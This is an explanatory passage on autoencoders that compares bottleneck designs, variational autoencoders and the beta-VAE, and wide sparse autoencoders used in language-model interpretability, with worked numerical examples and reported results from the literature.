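# Wide sparse autoencoders compared with bottleneck and variational autoencoders: why interpretability expands the code instead of compressing it

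## What an autoencoder is and what its width decides

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Between input and output it computes a list of numbers called the code, which is usually what its users want. Researchers have worked with autoencoders since the 1980s, at first mainly to shrink data or to find properties of it that help with another task, and later also to generate new data. In the 2020s interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, began using them to look inside language models. The designs differ most visibly in the width of the code, which ranges from far fewer numbers than the input to hundreds of times as many.

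### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder consists of two functions, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the input *x*, a vector of *d* numbers, and computes the code *z*, a vector of *m* numbers. Each entry of the code is called a latent. The decoder takes the code and computes the reconstruction *r*, also a vector of *d* numbers. Training adjusts the weights of both functions to make the reconstruction error small. According to the survey *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), the most common measure of this error is the squared distance ‖*x* − *r*‖², summed over the training examples. Training needs no labels, because the target for each input is the input itself.

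Suppose the data are pairs of numbers in which the second is usually about twice the first. One latent is then almost enough to reconstruct them. Suppose the encoder computes *z* = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ and the decoder returns the pair (*z*, 2*z*). The input (2, 4) gives *z* = 2, and the decoder returns (2, 4) with no error. The input (3, 5) gives *z* = 2.6 and the reconstruction (2.6, 5.2), with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The input (5, 0) breaks the pattern, and its reconstruction, (1, 2), has a much larger squared error of 20. The latent encodes an input's position along the line of typical pairs but not its distance from that line.

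The decoder in this example multiplies its one latent by a fixed direction, (1, 2). The decoders that interpretability researchers use do the same with many latents:

*r* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant offset and each *d*ᵢ is a direction in input space, one for each latent. The set of these directions is the dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write their reconstructions in this form in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, and point out that it is an old form, an ordinary linear factorisation.

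### Width and the copying problem

A code is undercomplete if it has fewer latents than the input has dimensions (*m* < *d*), complete if the two numbers are equal, and overcomplete if it has more latents than the input has dimensions. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is also called overcomplete. The expansion factor is *m* divided by *d*, which is 0.5 for the example above. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on vectors of 512 numbers with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents).

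If the example gets a second latent, the encoder can pass on both numbers, and the error falls to zero for every pair, including (5, 0). But the code is then just a copy of the input, and the autoencoder no longer reflects the doubling pattern. Bengio, Courville and Vincent describe this danger for overcomplete autoencoders in *Representation Learning* (2012). Such a network can duplicate its input and reconstruct it perfectly without extracting anything more meaningful.

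Plain duplication is only one of the solutions with zero error. The encoder could instead compute the sum and difference of the two numbers, turning (3, 5) into (8, −2). The decoder would then recover (3, 5) by taking half the sum and half the difference of 8 and −2. In general, let a linear encoder be a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *d* columns, and a linear decoder a matrix *V* with *d* rows and *m* columns. The reconstruction *VWx* is exact for every input *x* whenever *VW* is the identity matrix. If *m* is at least *d*, infinitely many pairs of matrices satisfy this condition. They produce different codes with zero error, so the error is no basis for preferring one code to another.

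Even with its directions fixed, an overcomplete dictionary gives one input many exact codes. For example, a dictionary in two dimensions can have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The input (4, 4) is four times the first direction plus four times the second, which gives the code (4, 4, 0). It is also four times the third direction alone, which gives (0, 0, 4). The number of non-zero latents, called L0, is two for the first code and one for the second. Researchers usually report L0 as an average over many inputs. *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning* (2020) shows how an objective can include L0. For a dictionary *D* and an input *x*, the code is the *z* that minimises ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀, where ‖*z*‖₀ is L0 and *λ* is the penalty for each non-zero entry.

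A linear network with fewer latents than input dimensions cannot copy every input exactly, because the product *VW* has rank at most *m* and some input directions are lost. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in the chapter *Autoencoders* of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) that, with a linear decoder and squared error, the best undercomplete code keeps the same subspace as PCA. Minimizing the error determines this subspace but not the individual latents, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* reviews results showing that a uniform penalty on the squared weights limits the possible mixings to rotations and reflections, while a penalty with unequal strengths lets the network recover the separate principal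 components in order.

*Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) suggests that training can actually find a useless copy among all the possible solutions. It gives a theory of very wide autoencoders whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. With no constraint, and with latents that pass through a rectifier (ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone), the network learns the identity. The rectifier is proportional, in that doubling a positive input doubles the output. With functions that lack this property, the result is nearly as useless. The network returns the input multiplied by a factor that varies mildly from one input to the next, and it copies accurately only the kind of data it met in training. The theory covers only this special architecture.

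A narrow code doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder learns anything useful either. Goodfellow and his co-authors imagine an autoencoder with a single latent and an extremely powerful encoder and decoder. The encoder could number the training examples 1, 2 and so on, and the decoder could in effect look up each number in a stored table. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the code would hold only each example's number. They add that this does not occur in practice. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, treat the same case as an extreme form of overfitting. How much the width of the code limits an autoencoder therefore depends on what its encoder and decoder can compute.

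### Constraints

Every autoencoder needs a restriction that prevents or penalizes copying the input. *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) treats this as a condition for any non-trivial solution. A bottleneck autoencoder has few latents. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code and keeps the code close to a prior, a probability distribution that the designer chooses in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets only a few latents be active, meaning non-zero, for any one input, usually because its training loss penalizes activity. A denoising autoencoder has to recover the clean input from a corrupted version, and a contractive autoencoder is penalized when small changes in the input change its code.

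Only the bottleneck restricts width; sparse and noisy codes can be narrow or wide. Goodfellow and his co-authors treat the VAE separately from regularised autoencoders because its training approximately maximises the probability of the data instead of rewarding accurate copying of the input. In their account, a VAE can have an overcomplete code without any additional penalty. Comparing a narrow VAE with a wide SAE therefore changes both the number of latents and the restriction on them.

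### What people want from a code

Compression is the oldest of the purposes relevant here. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) describes it as trying to explain as much of the variation in the data as possible with *m* numbers, where *m* is far smaller than *d*. Success is easy to measure by fixing the code length and comparing errors.

To generate new samples after training, we draw a code at random and run the decoder on it, without using the encoder. The output should resemble the training data without repeating any of it. A small reconstruction error does not guarantee this. The serial-number autoencoder above reconstructs every training example perfectly, but a code of 2.5 has no particular meaning.

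Another purpose is to produce a readable list of what an input contains. Each latent should then stand for one thing that a person can name, and should be active when that thing is present. In an SAE for speeches in the United States Congress, Peng and colleagues describe one latent that corresponds to the national debt or the debt ceiling, another to postal reform, and another to people named Katie or Kathryn. Nobody had specified these topics beforehand, whereas the designers of concept bottleneck models choose the network's concepts before training. A list of contents may be long, so additional latents are not the drawback they would be if the goal were a short code.

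Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether such a list is good. Bricken and colleagues ask for three things instead: people can describe when a latent is active, they can describe its effect on later computation in a way that fits the first description, and the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They also looked for a single number that would track success, as test error does elsewhere in machine learning, but as of 2023 they had found none that satisfied them.

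### A network's activations as the input

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that sparse autoencoders are typically used to learn features for another task, such as classification. Interpretability researchers want the readable list itself, for the internal state of an already trained network. When such a network processes an image or a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its output is one number in that vector. Bricken and colleagues ran text through a small single-layer language model, collected the outputs of 512 neurons, and trained their autoencoders on 8 billion of the resulting vectors. Each input to an autoencoder was therefore the model's response to a piece of text rather than the text itself.

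The list should contain features. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Zoom In* as a deliberately speculative claim about image-recognition networks. Usage has since widened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also counts curved, low-dimensional surfaces as features, and requires that raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept. Bricken and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, often write "feature" when they mean a latent. The distinction matters because a latent is part of the autoencoder, and researchers have to test whether it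 matches anything the original network represents.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron stood for one thing, the list of neurons could serve as the list of features, and no autoencoder would be necessary. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images they generated to excite the neuron strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron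 in a small language model.

Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. But they found most of the neurons they studied understandable, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the MLP blocks of language models (the part of each layer that Bricken and colleagues also examined) are as sparse a basis for describing the model's computation as SAE latents. An autoencoder is worth training only if it improves on the neurons themselves, which is harder than the striking examples of polysemantic neurons suggest.

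A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them an overcomplete set of directions (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Bricken and colleagues show another reason a neuron can be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally frequent features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models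 with readable neurons by forcing very few to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture would not solve the problem, and turned to autoencoders that decompose a model's activations after it is trained.

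## Hinton and Salakhutdinov's bottleneck autoencoder for handwritten digits

An autoencoder built for compression has far fewer latents than input dimensions, unlike those that Bricken and colleagues trained, which have at least as many. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, trained one that turns an image of a handwritten digit into 30 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels whose intensities range from 0 to 1.

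### From 784 pixels to 30 latents

The encoder's four layers turn the 784 pixels into 1,000 numbers, then 500, then 250, and finally the 30-number code. The decoder uses the same sizes in reverse. Every unit outside the code computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the logistic function *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose output lies between 0 and 1. The 30 latents are linear, meaning each is a weighted sum plus a constant and can take any value.

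Such a deep network was hard to train in 2006. On a simpler set of images, Hinton and Salakhutdinov found that a deep autoencoder with small random starting weights learned only to output the average training image, even when trained for a long time. They therefore pretrained the network, training its layers one at a time before training them all together.

Pretraining treats each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network whose hidden units switch on and off at random. For the first pair, the visible layer is the image. Each hidden unit switches on with probability *σ*(*b* + Σ *vᵢwᵢ*), where *b* is the unit's bias, *vᵢ* is the value of pixel *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight connecting them. The hidden units then produce an image of their own through the same weights, which Hinton and Salakhutdinov call a confabulation, and respond to that image in turn.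 The weight between pixel *i* and hidden unit *j* changes by

Δ*wᵢⱼ* = *ε*(⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩data − ⟨*vᵢhⱼ*⟩recon)

The two averages measure how often the pixel and the hidden unit are on together, first for real images and then for confabulations, and *ε* is the learning rate. If they are on together for 30% of the real images and 20% of the confabulations, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.01. Over many steps, the confabulations come to resemble the data. Each pair of layers trains for 50 passes through the training set. The activities of its hidden units then serve as the data for the next pair, and so on down to the code.

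After pretraining, Hinton and Salakhutdinov stacked the layers into an encoder and gave the decoder the same weights in reverse order. They replaced the random switching with deterministic, real-valued outputs and fine-tuned all the weights together for 200 passes. Fine-tuning minimised the cross-entropy between the original pixels and the reconstruction, an error measure suited to values between 0 and 1.

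The first hidden layer, with 1,000 units, is wider than the image. An ordinary autoencoder with one such layer could copy its input, but Hinton and Salakhutdinov explain that pretraining rewards confabulations with the same distribution as the data, rather than accurate copies of individual images. The random on-off states also limit how much information each hidden unit can carry. For a set of face images, they used 2,000 hidden units for 625 pixels, because a real-valued pixel holds more information than a unit that is either on or off. The number of units in a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much information the layer can transmit. For digits, cutting the first layer from 1,000 units to 500 changed the results very little.

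Pretraining is no longer necessary for these networks. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) trained the same autoencoders from well-chosen random weights, using ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

### Reconstruction errors

Hinton and Salakhutdinov compared the autoencoder with PCA and with a variant they call logistic PCA, which has logistic output units and no hidden layers apart from the code. They ran the comparison on digits, patches of photographed faces, and artificial images of curves. The errors below are summed over the pixels of each image, then averaged over images. The errors are comparable only within one kind of image, because the faces have a different intensity scale.

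| Images | Method | Numbers in the code | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Deep autoencoder | 30 | 3.00 |
| Digits | Logistic PCA | 30 | 8.01 |
| Digits | PCA | 30 | 13.87 |
| Faces | Deep autoencoder | 30 | 126 |
| Faces | PCA | 30 | 135 |
| Curves | Deep autoencoder | 6 | 1.44 |
| Curves | Logistic PCA | 6 | 7.64 |
| Curves | Logistic PCA | 18 | 2.45 |
| Curves | PCA | 18 | 5.90 |

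A squared error of 3.00 over 784 pixels is a typical error of about 0.06 per pixel, compared with 0.13 for PCA. More than half of the improvement over PCA comes from the logistic output units, which suit digits because most of their pixels are close to 0 or 1. The additional layers account for the rest, reducing the error from 8.01 to 3.00. PCA had an advantage in this comparison because it minimises squared error directly, while the autoencoder minimised cross-entropy.

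The result for faces is much weaker. Hinton and Salakhutdinov scaled the pixels in the 625-pixel face patches to an average variance of 1, so a patch has a total variance of about 625. The autoencoder leaves roughly 20% of this variance unexplained, and PCA leaves roughly 22%. They argue that squared error understates the difference because the autoencoder recovers more of the fine detail that people notice, which may be true, but they report no measurement of it.

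Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested the network on new images and saw no overfitting, which suggests that it had not memorised the digits like the serial-number autoencoder of the previous section. The encoder and decoder together have about 2.8 million weights, while 30 principal components of 784 numbers each amount to 23,520. Storing the digits in compressed form requires keeping the decoder as well as the codes. For 60,000 images, the codes take 1.8 million numbers and the decoder about 1.4 million, compared with 47 million pixel values. For a few hundred images, the decoder alone would take more numbers than the pixels.

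### The linear case

An autoencoder with only linear units can do no better than PCA. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described its complete error surface, the error as a function of all the weights. Let the data have mean zero, and let *λ*₁, *λ*₂, …, *λ*_d be the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. At a critical point of the surface, small changes in the weights do not alter the error to first order. At every critical point where all *m* latents are in use, the network keeps *m* of the components and drops the others, and its average squared error is the sum of the *λ*ᵢ of the dropped components.

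For example, suppose the data have variances 9, 4 and 1 along three components and the autoencoder has two latents. The error is 1 if it keeps the first two components, 4 if it keeps the first and third, and 9 if it keeps the second and third. Baldi and Hornik proved that only the best of these choices is a minimum. The others are saddle points, where some small change to the weights lowers the error, so there is no inferior minimum for gradient descent to converge to. Their result also shows that the error on an input outside the training data depends only on its distance from the subspace of the first *m* components.

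If an autoencoder's decoder is linear, making its encoder nonlinear cannot bring the squared error on the training data below that of PCA with the same number of dimensions. *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* (Bourlard and Kamp, 1988) showed this for networks with one hidden layer, and concluded that linear algebra could find the best weights without gradient descent. A linear decoder adds up *m* fixed directions in varying amounts, so every reconstruction lies in the same flat *m*-dimensional subspace, whatever the encoder computes. PCA finds the flat subspace closest to the data and the closest point in it for each input. The SAEs used in interpretability research also have linear decoders, so an SAE with fewer latents than input dimensions could not beat PCA in this way either. Later tests on language-model activations also use PCA as a baseline.

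Japkowicz and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, show that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden units behave differently from PCA and can outperform it at classification. The error of a linear autoencoder, as a function of the input, is flat or has a single valley, while that of a nonlinear one can have several separate valleys of well-reconstructed inputs. This is compatible with Bourlard and Kamp's theorem, which concerns the lowest reconstruction error a particular architecture can reach, not which solution training will find or how useful the code will be for another task. The theorem does not cover Hinton and Salakhutdinov's network, because the network's decoder has several nonlinear layers and can produce reconstructions that lie on a curved surface.

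### Why the individual latents have no fixed meaning

Reconstruction error determines which subspace a linear autoencoder keeps, but not the axes within it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two latents, where *z*₁ measures a digit's slant and *z*₂ its stroke thickness, both relative to the average digit. Ignoring the constant offset, the decoder computes *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂. A digit with a slant of 4 and a thickness of 2 has the code (4, 2) and the reconstruction 4*d*₁ + 2*d*₂.

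Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

*z*₁′ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *z*₂′ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

and rotate the decoder's directions to match:

*d*₁′ = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2 and *d*₂′ = (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/√2

The code (4, 2) becomes approximately (4.24, −1.41). The new decoder returns 3(*d*₁ + *d*₂) − (*d*₂ − *d*₁), which still equals 4*d*₁ + 2*d*₂. Every other input also keeps its old reconstruction, so the error is the same for any data set. But neither latent now stands for a single property, because the first increases with both slant and thickness and the second measures thickness minus slant.

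For example, a digit with a slant of 4 and average thickness has the original code (4, 0), with one active latent, and the rotated code (2.83, −2.83), with two. A penalty on the number of active latents would be lower for the original code. The sum of the squared latents is 16 for both codes, so a penalty on that sum would not distinguish them. The Gaussian prior of a standard VAE has the same rotation symmetry.

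Rotations are only one kind of permitted change. With *W* and *V* again as the encoder and decoder matrices, let *C* be any invertible matrix with *m* rows and columns. Then

(*VC*⁻¹)(*CW*) = *VW*

The encoder *CW* and the decoder *VC*⁻¹ produce exactly the same reconstructions as *W* and *V*. *C* can stretch and shear the code as well as rotate it. Baldi and Hornik expected training to arrive at a *C* that looks random. They thought this explained why earlier researchers had not noticed the connection with PCA in their simulations, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

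The nonlinear layers of Hinton and Salakhutdinov's autoencoder do not remove this freedom, because the 30 latents themselves are linear. If we multiply the weights and constants that produce the code by *C*, and the weights applied to it by *C*⁻¹, the first hidden layer of the decoder receives the same inputs as before and every reconstructed digit is unchanged. Training ends at one code, but which one depends on the starting weights and the details of the procedure. If latent 17 turned out to track slant, the reconstruction error would not explain why, and a second training run could spread slant over all 30 latents.

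None of this was a problem for how Hinton and Salakhutdinov used their codes. They trained another autoencoder with only two latents and plotted the digits as points in a plane, where the ten classes separated better than with two principal components. A rotation would turn the whole plot but leave its clusters intact. They also trained an autoencoder on newswire stories, each represented by the frequencies of 2,000 common word stems, and reduced every story to ten numbers. To find similar stories, they compared the angles between codes, and retrieved more stories on the same topic than a standard method based on PCA. Rotations preserve these angles too, though stretching and shearing do not. Both uses depend on the codes' positions relative to each other, so nobody has to interpret individual latents.

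### Data near a curved surface

A narrow code with a nonlinear decoder works best when the data lie close to a curved surface of low dimension. For example, the five points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) all lie on the curve *y* = *x*². One latent is enough to describe them exactly, because the encoder can pass on *x* and the decoder can return (*x*, *x*²). PCA with one component keeps only the vertical coordinate, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the variance is larger vertically (2.8) than horizontally (2). It reconstructs both (−2, 4) and (2, 4) as (0, 4), and its average squared error over the five points is 2. PCA needs two components to describe the points exactly because they don't lie on a straight line.

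Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested an autoencoder on images of curves, each drawn smoothly through three random points in the plane. The six coordinates of these points determine all 784 pixels, but in a highly nonlinear way. Moving one point a short distance makes some pixels dark and others light, and moving it further affects different pixels. The autoencoder had a code of six latents and reconstructed new curves almost perfectly, with an error of 1.44. Standard PCA had an error of 5.90, even with 18 numbers per image.

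This is strong evidence for the argument because the experimenters knew the true dimension in advance, which nobody does for natural data. Handwritten digits plausibly lie near a surface with few dimensions, since slant, stroke thickness and the proportions of loops all vary continuously and almost no random arrangement of 784 pixels looks like a digit. The large improvement over PCA on digits is consistent with this. The small improvement on faces may mean that 30 numbers are too few to encode face patches, or that a flat subspace already fits the patches fairly well.

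The code can be this small largely because the decoder stores structure that the inputs share. In the example with five points, the decoder contains the rule that the second coordinate is the square of the first, so the code can leave it out. Similarly, the digit decoder contains what digits have in common, and the code only has to specify how one digit differs from others. This suits compression, but it makes it harder to read off what an input contains, because much of the structure is in several layers of weights that are themselves hard to interpret.

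### More properties than latents

Every handwritten digit has a slant and a stroke thickness, but many other kinds of data have properties that are usually absent. For example, most speeches in Congress do not mention postal reform, and most text is not in Korean. Suppose there are 1,000 such properties and each input has exactly five of them. An autoencoder with 30 latents cannot give each property its own latent. If every property affects at least one latent, some latent must respond to at least 34 properties.

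The 30 latents may have enough capacity to encode any five of the 1,000 properties. There are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose the five, and if each latent can take only three distinguishable values, there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible codes. A powerful enough encoder and decoder could in principle assign a different code to each combination and recover all five properties without error. But a person looking at one latent would see a number that depends on dozens of unrelated properties, much like a polysemantic neuron in a language model, so only the decoder could use the information.

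With a linear decoder, the bottleneck also loses some information, usually about rare properties first. Suppose properties occur independently, and each one, when present, adds a vector of length 1 to the input, perpendicular to the vectors of all other properties. A property with frequency *p* then contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a property present in half of the inputs and about 0.001 for one present in a thousandth of them. By Baldi and Hornik's result, the best linear bottleneck keeps the directions with the largest variance. It would therefore drop every rare property before the common one, even if each rare property is exactly what a user would want to know about the few inputs that have it.

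A bottleneck also uses the same latents for every input, so a plain "1" takes up 30 numbers, as does an elaborate "8". A code that lists 1,000 properties needs 1,000 latents, nearly all of them inactive for any particular input, and a narrow code has none it can leave inactive.

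## The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

A bottleneck autoencoder has to compress its input because it has few latents. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can have many latents and still compress, because noise limits how precisely each one records the input. Kingma and Welling (2013) developed the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a method for fitting a probability model to data. Other researchers later hoped that limiting the latents' precision would also give each one its own meaning, which training on reconstruction error alone cannot do.

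### The model and its loss

Kingma and Welling begin with a model of how the data could have been generated. The model draws a code *z* from a prior *p*(*z*), and the decoder maps *z* to a probability distribution *p*(*x*|*z*) over inputs. In their main example, the prior is a standard Gaussian, under which the latents are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. For binary images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is on.

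Training should make the observed data probable under the model. The probability of one input is an average over all possible codes:

*p*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*) d*z*

With a neural network as the decoder, this integral has no usable closed form. Estimating it from random codes would also be very inefficient, since almost none of them decode to anything like the image in question. Kingma and Welling therefore train an encoder to propose suitable codes. For each input it outputs a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), and we can rewrite the integral as an average (E) over codes from that distribution:

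log *p*(*x*) = log E[*p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*) / *q*(*z*|*x*)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives

log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A VAE's loss is the negative of this bound, which is the sum of a reconstruction error and the KL term. For black and white pixels, the reconstruction error is the cross-entropy, as in Hinton and Salakhutdinov's network. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed noise variance *s*², it is ‖*x* − *r*‖²/(2*s*²) plus a constant. The KL term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

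A latent with just two values, 0 and 1, shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the prior gives each value a probability of ½, and the decoder gives some input a probability of 0.8 if *z* = 0 and 0.2 if *z* = 1. Then *p*(*x*) is 0.5, and log *p*(*x*) is −0.69. By Bayes' rule, the true posterior (the distribution of codes given the input) gives *z* = 0 a probability of 0.8. An encoder that matches this posterior has an average log-probability of −0.50 and a KL term of 0.19, so the bound equals log *p*(*x*), or −0.69. An encoder that gives both values equal probability has a KL term of zero, but its bound is −0.92. If the encoder always chooses *z* = 0, the log-probability improves to −0.22, but the KL term rises to ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound is again about −0.92. In general, the bound falls short of log *p*(*x*) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior.

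### Sampling and the KL formula

The encoder of a standard VAE uses the input to compute a mean *μⱼ* and a standard deviation *σⱼ* for each latent *j*. The code is a random draw from the Gaussian with these parameters. The covariance is diagonal, so the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling chose this form for simplicity and note that the method does not require it.

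Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with the encoder's outputs, and a random draw has no derivative. The solution, known as the reparameterisation trick, is to draw noise *εⱼ* from a standard Gaussian and compute

*zⱼ* = *μⱼ* + *σⱼεⱼ*

The randomness is now an additional input, and *zⱼ* is an ordinary function of the mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise draw of −0.5, the latent is 0.95. Raising the mean by 0.01 raises the latent by 0.01, and raising the standard deviation by 0.01 lowers it by 0.005. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough when they averaged gradients over batches of about 100 inputs.

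The KL term needs no sampling when both distributions are Gaussian:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (*μⱼ*² + *σⱼ*² − ln *σⱼ*² − 1)

For a single latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, this is ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.31 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The mean contributes 0.5 nats and the small standard deviation contributes the other 1.81. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing, but its value is pure noise.

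### Noise as a limit on information

A latent in an ordinary autoencoder has essentially unlimited precision, as the serial-number autoencoder illustrates. In a VAE, the decoder receives only a noisy version of the mean, so it can hardly distinguish two inputs whose means differ by much less than *σ*.

Suppose the means of one latent vary over the data with a variance of 0.99 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the total variance is 1, like the prior's. The average KL term is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the latent can convey roughly as much as a choice among ten equally likely values. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the total variance were still 1, the latent could convey a choice among roughly a hundred values, and the average KL term would be 4.61 nats. Each halving of the noise's standard deviation adds 0.69 nats, or one bit. In general, the average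 KL term is an upper limit on the information that the noisy code carries about the input. Encoding a different serial number for each of 60,000 digit images would therefore require an average KL term of at least ln 60,000, or about 11 nats.

Without the squared mean in the KL term, the encoder could spread its means so far apart that noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly mattered. A latent with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 adds 50 nats to the KL term. The encoder can be precise with a smaller KL penalty by reducing the noise instead, and it can reduce it by a different amount for each latent and each input.

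The number of latents therefore matters less than in a bottleneck autoencoder. Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with different code sizes on MNIST digits and on a small set of face images. Extra latents did not cause overfitting, which they attribute to the regularising effect of the variational bound. Noise also helps generate new samples. During training the decoder has to reconstruct each image from a whole neighbourhood of codes, so nearby codes tend to give similar images.

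### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one thing in the loss. They multiplied the KL term by a constant *β*:

loss = reconstruction error + *β* · KL

With *β* = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. The formula comes from seeking the best reconstruction while keeping the KL term below some limit, with *β* as the multiplier that enforces the limit. At *β* = 1, a latent with a KL term of 2.30 nats is worth using if it improves the log-probability of the reconstruction by more than 2.30 nats. At *β* = 4, the improvement must exceed 9.2 nats. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) similarly describes *β* as constricting the effective capacity of the latent bottleneck.

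The β-VAE was designed to learn a disentangled code, in which each latent responds to one of the factors that generated the data and hardly at all to the others. For photographs of faces, one latent might encode the direction of the head and another might encode the hairstyle. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that a tight limit on the information in the code, together with a prior whose latents are independent, would push the network to encode independent factors in separate latents.

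To test this, Higgins and colleagues needed data with known factors, so they drew 737,280 images of 64 × 64 pixels, now known as the dSprites data set. The images combine three shapes (a square, an oval and a heart) with 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. The networks had ten latents. To score a trained encoder, they chose a factor, such as size, and generated pairs of images that matched in this factor and varied randomly in the rest. They computed how much each latent's mean differed between the two images of a pair and averaged these differences over many pairs. A linear classifier was trained to predict the shared factor from these averages. This is easy with a disentangled code, because the latent for the shared factor barely differs between the two images.

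| Code | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, trained with partial labels | 99.3% |
| β-VAE with *β* = 4 | 99.23% |
| Ten principal components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, a different kind of generative network | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Ten independent components (ICA) | 42.03% |

The β-VAE nearly matched the true factors without any labels, while the ordinary VAE did worse than PCA. In the β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues identified one latent for each position coordinate, one for size and two for rotation, which behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. They identified none for shape. The remaining latents had KL terms close to zero.

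A score of 99% does not show that each latent depends on only one factor, though. Suppose two factors vary equally widely and a perfect two-latent code is rotated by 20 degrees. The average changes in the two latents are then in the ratio 0.34 to 0.94 when one factor is held constant, and 0.94 to 0.34 when the other is. A linear classifier separates these cases easily, even though each latent now depends on both factors. At 45 degrees, both latents change by the same average amount whichever factor is held constant, so the classifier can only guess.

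Higgins and colleagues found that raising *β* helps only up to a point. Codes mixed the factors when *β* was low, because the code had too much capacity, and again when *β* was high, because it had too little for all the factors. Wider codes needed larger values of *β*. Reconstructions became blurrier as *β* rose, and the network could lose factors that change few pixels. Like the rare properties that a linear bottleneck drops, these may be what a reader most wants to know about. The best value also varied widely between data sets, and Higgins and colleagues used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

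### Rotations and the impossibility theorem

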